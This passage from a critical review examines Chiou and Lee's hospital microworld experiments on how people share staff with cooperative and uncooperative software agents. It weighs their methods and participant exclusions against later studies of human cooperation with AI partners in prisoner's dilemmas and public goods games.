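Chiou acknowledges that the changes to the interface and the agents make it difficult to credit the form of exchange alone, but she still writes in her conclusions that reciprocal exchange led to more exchanges and higher joint scores. She also suggests that it might remedy the narrowing of attention during a rush. To show that the form of exchange caused the improvement, an experiment would need to use the same screen and agent speed for both forms and assign people to one of them at random.

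The larger number of exchanges may also overstate how much the two sides cooperated. If an agent sends an unwanted surgeon and the participant sends her back, the game records two transfers, but neither hospital is better off. This was less likely in the earlier game, where staff moved only after one side had asked for them.

Participants sent staff during their quiet period without being asked, although they could have kept them all. This result does not depend on the comparison. The earlier experiments had shown only that people would answer requests.

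### Did sharing help at all?

Chiou also asked whether the pairs did better than they could have without sharing. She simulated an ideal player who needed four seconds for an assignment and always received the right type of patient at the right moment. Without exchanging staff, this player could treat 21 patients when the rush came early and 16 when it came late, so the benchmark for two such players is 37. This is well below the roughly 46 patients that the nurses could treat in a steady flow, because the simulation includes time for assignments and counts only whole patients.

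Chiou labelled any pair with a joint score of 38 or more as having benefited from cooperation. If the simulation is right, no pair could reach 38 without sharing, so these pairs must have gained from it. Pairs with lower scores may also have benefited, but she notes that the benchmark misses these gains. For example, a slow participant who would have reached a joint score of 31 alone might reach 35 with the agent's help.

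The average pair scored 35.97, just below the benchmark, so it is unclear from the scores how much sharing helped the typical participant. A group that played the same game with sharing switched off would have been a fairer comparison than an ideal player.

### Two people who gave nothing

Two participants never gave the agent any staff in either trial. Chiou removed them from the analysis and recruited two more people to bring the total back to 50. She argues that their data contained no giving to examine and would have greatly skewed the results.

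However, the study was about whether people cooperate, so a participant giving nothing counts as a result. Neither participant seems to have misunderstood the game or set out to be selfish. The researchers had watched every participant use every function in practice, and both scored fairly high on the trust questionnaire. One of them explained, "I was going so fast I forgot the other agent." The new design was meant to overcome this same narrowing of attention.

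Removing these two participants matters little for joint performance. If both had reached joint scores of only 25, including them would have lowered the average from 35.97 to about 35.5. Their removal could matter much more for reciprocity, where a person who receives staff and gives none scores −100 per cent. If both had played with the low-cooperation agent, adding two such scores to a group of 25 with an average of 15 per cent would lower that average to 6.5 per cent, close to the figure for the high-cooperation agent. If both had played with the high-cooperation agent, including them would instead have widened the gap between the agents.

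### Combining the two

Chiou advises designers to combine the two forms, so that people and agents can both ask for staff and give them unasked. She did not test this combination, but it would address a weakness in each game. An agent that offers help does not depend on an overloaded person remembering to ask. A person who makes a request tells the agent what they need, so the agent does not have to guess from a count of spare staff, which a half-filled room can distort.

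## Do the findings hold for other people and other agents?

Participants in China, like those in the United States, gave more staff to a high-cooperation agent than to a low-cooperation one. In *Reciprocity and Its Neurological Correlates in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2020), Li, Dong and colleagues had 30 people play a hospital microworld with both agents while sensors recorded activity at the front of the brain. Performance was also higher with the high-cooperation agent. Chiou was one of the researchers, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but it reduces the likelihood that the American result applies only to people in one university town.

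Li and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour can calibrate how cooperative people are. But as in the 2016 experiments, a person who receives more nurses also has more to lend.

### Who took part

Chiou calls her sample biased because most participants were young adults who lived or worked near a university. She says this makes her results easier to compare with similar studies but adds little to what we know about human cooperation in general, including how it differs between cultures. The Chinese experiment begins to address these cultural differences.

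Chiou points out that people who train with automation for a real job may have different attitudes towards it than her participants did. People who work with it for long periods may also tire. Chiou could not observe either effect because she kept her sessions to an hour to save money and avoid fatigue.

### What the brain measurements add

Li and colleagues used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which sensors on the head shine near-infrared light through the skull and measure how much comes back. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, so researchers can use the returning light to estimate activity near the brain's surface. An advantage of this method is that participants don't have to stop playing to report how hard they are working.

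The researchers found high activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the upper side of the forehead, when people worked with the high-cooperation agent. They infer from other patterns of prefrontal activity that cooperation may sometimes take more mental effort than necessary. They advise designers to aim for an appropriate level of cooperation instead of the highest possible.

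This region helps people hold information in mind, and it often becomes more active when a task is harder. The extra activity is therefore reasonable evidence of extra effort, but it doesn't show what the effort was for. A participant might have been thinking about the agent's intentions, or just keeping track of more nurses coming and going. To separate the two, researchers could repeat the same staff transfers but tell participants that the transfers followed a fixed timetable. If the activity stayed equally high, the transfers would explain it better than thoughts about a partner would.

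The measurement is also slow, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond. In that time a participant may have assigned a patient, answered a request and collected a nurse, so the measurement is better for comparing whole periods of play than for explaining one decision.

### Would people treat a human neighbour the same way?

None of the original experiments included a human partner. Chiou declines to speculate about what participants would have done if they had thought a person was running the other hospital. She notes that some earlier studies found that people treat machines and other people differently, while others found close similarities. She advises designers to test for a difference.

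In Chiou's interviews after the third experiment, nine of the 50 participants mentioned the agent's intentions, and eight mentioned outside circumstances that affected it. So at least some people talked about the program as something with aims, but this doesn't mean that they gave it nurses for social reasons.

A direct test would use one program and tell half the participants that it was a person. If the participants who thought it was a machine gave it less staff, something besides the usefulness of nurses must have influenced them. If both groups gave the same amount, the result would be harder to interpret, because people might treat the neighbour as a partner in both cases or as a supply of staff in both.

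Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) ran this kind of test in groups in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Three people and one bot each received 100 tokens a round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common account. The computer multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so a player who put in one token got back only 0.375 of it. Some groups believed the fourth player was human, and others knew it was an AI. Among 236 participants, average contributions differed by less than half a token between the two kinds of group, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens.

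However, the bot's behaviour also made no significant difference, whether it contributed everything, nothing or the group's previous average. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had given what. If they did not react to a bot that gave nothing, it is not surprising that they did not react to its label. In the hospital game, by contrast, participants had only one neighbour and could see every nurse it sent.

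*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied pairs, which is closer to Chiou and Lee's arrangement. 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either the language model GPT-5.2 or another participant. If both players cooperated, they earned 30 points each, and if both defected, they earned 17 each. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

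Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds, although it nearly always opened by cooperating. A single chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference had borderline statistical significance overall and was not reliable in the last three of the seven games.

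The two groups differed in more than the partner, though Anwar and Georgalos treat that as the only difference. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 seconds to chat with a person, to allow for the model's slower replies. The two groups also played at different universities. The comparison still makes it doubtful that people always cooperate less with machines.

It is weaker evidence about the hospital agents, which could not hold a conversation. The nearest match is the group that played GPT-5.2 in silence, but no human pairs played in silence. We therefore don't know whether people would have cooperated more than 49 per cent of the time with a silent person.

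Researchers can also get a human comparison by starting with a task designed for people. In *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Shape Factory, a game for teams of six, so that one person could play with five language-model agents. They tested the system with 16 participants. Researchers could make the opposite change to Chiou and Lee's game by having a second person run the agent's hospital. It would be best to recruit human-human and human-agent pairs at the same time, because a comparison with old results would mix the effect of the partner with the effects of changes in the screen and the participants.

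### Do people take advantage of generous machines?

In some games, people exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 they had studied earlier in the United States (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*). Each person played once, with either a human or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could trust the second, who then chose whether both players got 70 points or the second got 100 and the first got nothing.

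Americans cooperated less with the AI than with people, and they felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Participants in Japan cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either. A result from one country may therefore not hold in another, even when both use advanced technology widely. The Chinese replication does not resolve this concern, because it compared two agents rather than an agent and a person.

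The hospital game offered much less temptation to exploit the agent, because keeping an idle nurse is of little use. Chiou observes that participants as a group did not exploit the high-cooperation agent by asking it for more staff and then refusing to return them, but this is weak evidence of goodwill because they had so little to gain.

Generosity can also bring diminishing returns. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas, and told them truthfully whether their partner was human or a machine. Partners exchanged messages before each choice and changed after every round. The researchers gave their language-model agents one of three characters:

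- Cooperative agents set out to help the participant, and they cooperated consistently.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, and they sometimes broke a promise to cooperate.
- Selfish agents pursued only their own interest, and they usually defected.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people, less with the cooperative agents, and least with the selfish ones. This fits Chiou and Lee's finding that people give more to a cooperative agent than to an uncooperative one, but it suggests that the most generous agent may not get the most in return. Wang and colleagues link occasional broken promises to higher cooperation, but the three kinds of agent also wrote different messages, so the broken promises may not have been the cause.

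A simulation suggests one reason why constant generosity might fail. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, modelled players who each decide whether to put one unit into a common pot. The computer multiplies the pot by a factor *r* and divides it equally among the players. Over thousands of simulated generations, strategies that earn more become more common.

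Take a group of five with *r* = 2. A player who contributes one unit gets back 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, so it pays to contribute nothing. Adding agents that always contribute makes the pot bigger but does not change this calculation. Now suppose that two of the player's four neighbours are agents that copy the player. Contributing then brings three units into the pot instead of one, and the player gets back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for a cost of 1. In general, contributing pays when

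*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) ÷ (*ρk* + 1),

where *k* is the number of neighbours and *ρ* is the proportion of them that copy the player. When players could instead control the agents, they evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves.

No people took part in the simulation, but the news report *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) refers to "human players". In the university's announcement, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Kish (2026) writes that the agents override natural human greed. The simulation shows which choice earns more under its rules. It does not test whether people would notice that an agent was copying them and change their behaviour.

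The agents in these studies differ most in what makes them cooperate:

| Agent | What its cooperation depended on |
|---|---|
| Chiou and Lee's hospital agents | The number of patients in the agent's waiting room and the staff it had free |
| GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos | The participant's earlier choices and any conversation |
| Bots in Mutzner and colleagues | A fixed rule (give everything or nothing) or the group's previous average |
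| Agents in Wang and colleagues | An assigned character and the messages before each choice |
| Copying agents in Hintze and Adami | The player's own likelihood of contributing |

Participants in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues each interacted with the AI only once, so it could not reward or punish anyone in a later round.

Chiou and Lee's agents met the same participant repeatedly but had no rule for rewarding or punishing them. An agent with a given queue and number of free staff was as likely to lend a nurse to someone who had refused all its requests as to someone who had accepted them all. Refusing could still backfire, because an agent short of staff built up a queue, and a longer queue made it less likely to lend. Participants had little chance of working this out, since the only sign they had of the agent's waiting room was a colour. The experiments therefore show how people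 respond to different levels of generosity, but they did not test how people would respond to an agent that openly returned favours.

### When both hospitals are busy

Chiou explains that keeping conflict between the hospitals small let her and Lee focus on how people responded to the agents. She suggests a later version in which the hospitals' demands conflict and people have to give up staff they need instead of staff they can spare.

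To test sacrifice for a shared goal, an experiment would need a lent nurse to do more good at the neighbouring hospital than at the lender's. Giving both hospitals a rush at the same time would not be enough. If both have more patients than their nurses can treat, moving one nurse for an interval shifts up to 1.6 patients from one hospital's total to the other's. The joint total stays the same unless the move also fixes a shortage of doctors or surgeons. It would rise if, for example, the neighbour's patients were more urgent and counted double, because the lender would lose 1.6 points and the neighbour would gain 3.2.

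Chiou also cautions that the microworld represents a generic situation for cooperation, not real hospital scheduling, and that results may change with the type of work and level of risk. A real manager who lost a nurse might endanger a patient, rather than just lose a few points as participants did.

The final count of patients is a poor measure of resilience too, and Chiou herself questions how useful it is. Two pairs could each treat 33 patients even though one had a full waiting room for a minute and the other for four. The method in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) would reveal the difference. It compares several measures of a group's welfare, moment by moment, with a baseline from a simulation without disruptions. It examines the decline to the worst point separately from the recovery after it, then combines the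 results into a score for each measure, where 1 means the group did as well as the baseline.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of these scores, which gives extra weight to low ones. For example, scores of 1 and 0.5 combine to 0.67, not the ordinary average of 0.75. In the hospital game, a trial with a steady flow of patients could be the baseline, and the number of free places in the waiting rooms could be one of the measures.

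### The 2021 review

Chiou and Lee's review *Trusting Automation* (online 2021, print 2023) develops the experiments' central idea that a person and an automated agent influence each other. Lee's earlier work had aimed for trust that matched what a machine could do. Chiou and Lee instead ask designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the person and the automation respond to each other. They propose that this responsiveness and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability as people and machines come to work as equals. The experiments support the interest in mutual influence but did not test how people and agents resolve conflicting goals.
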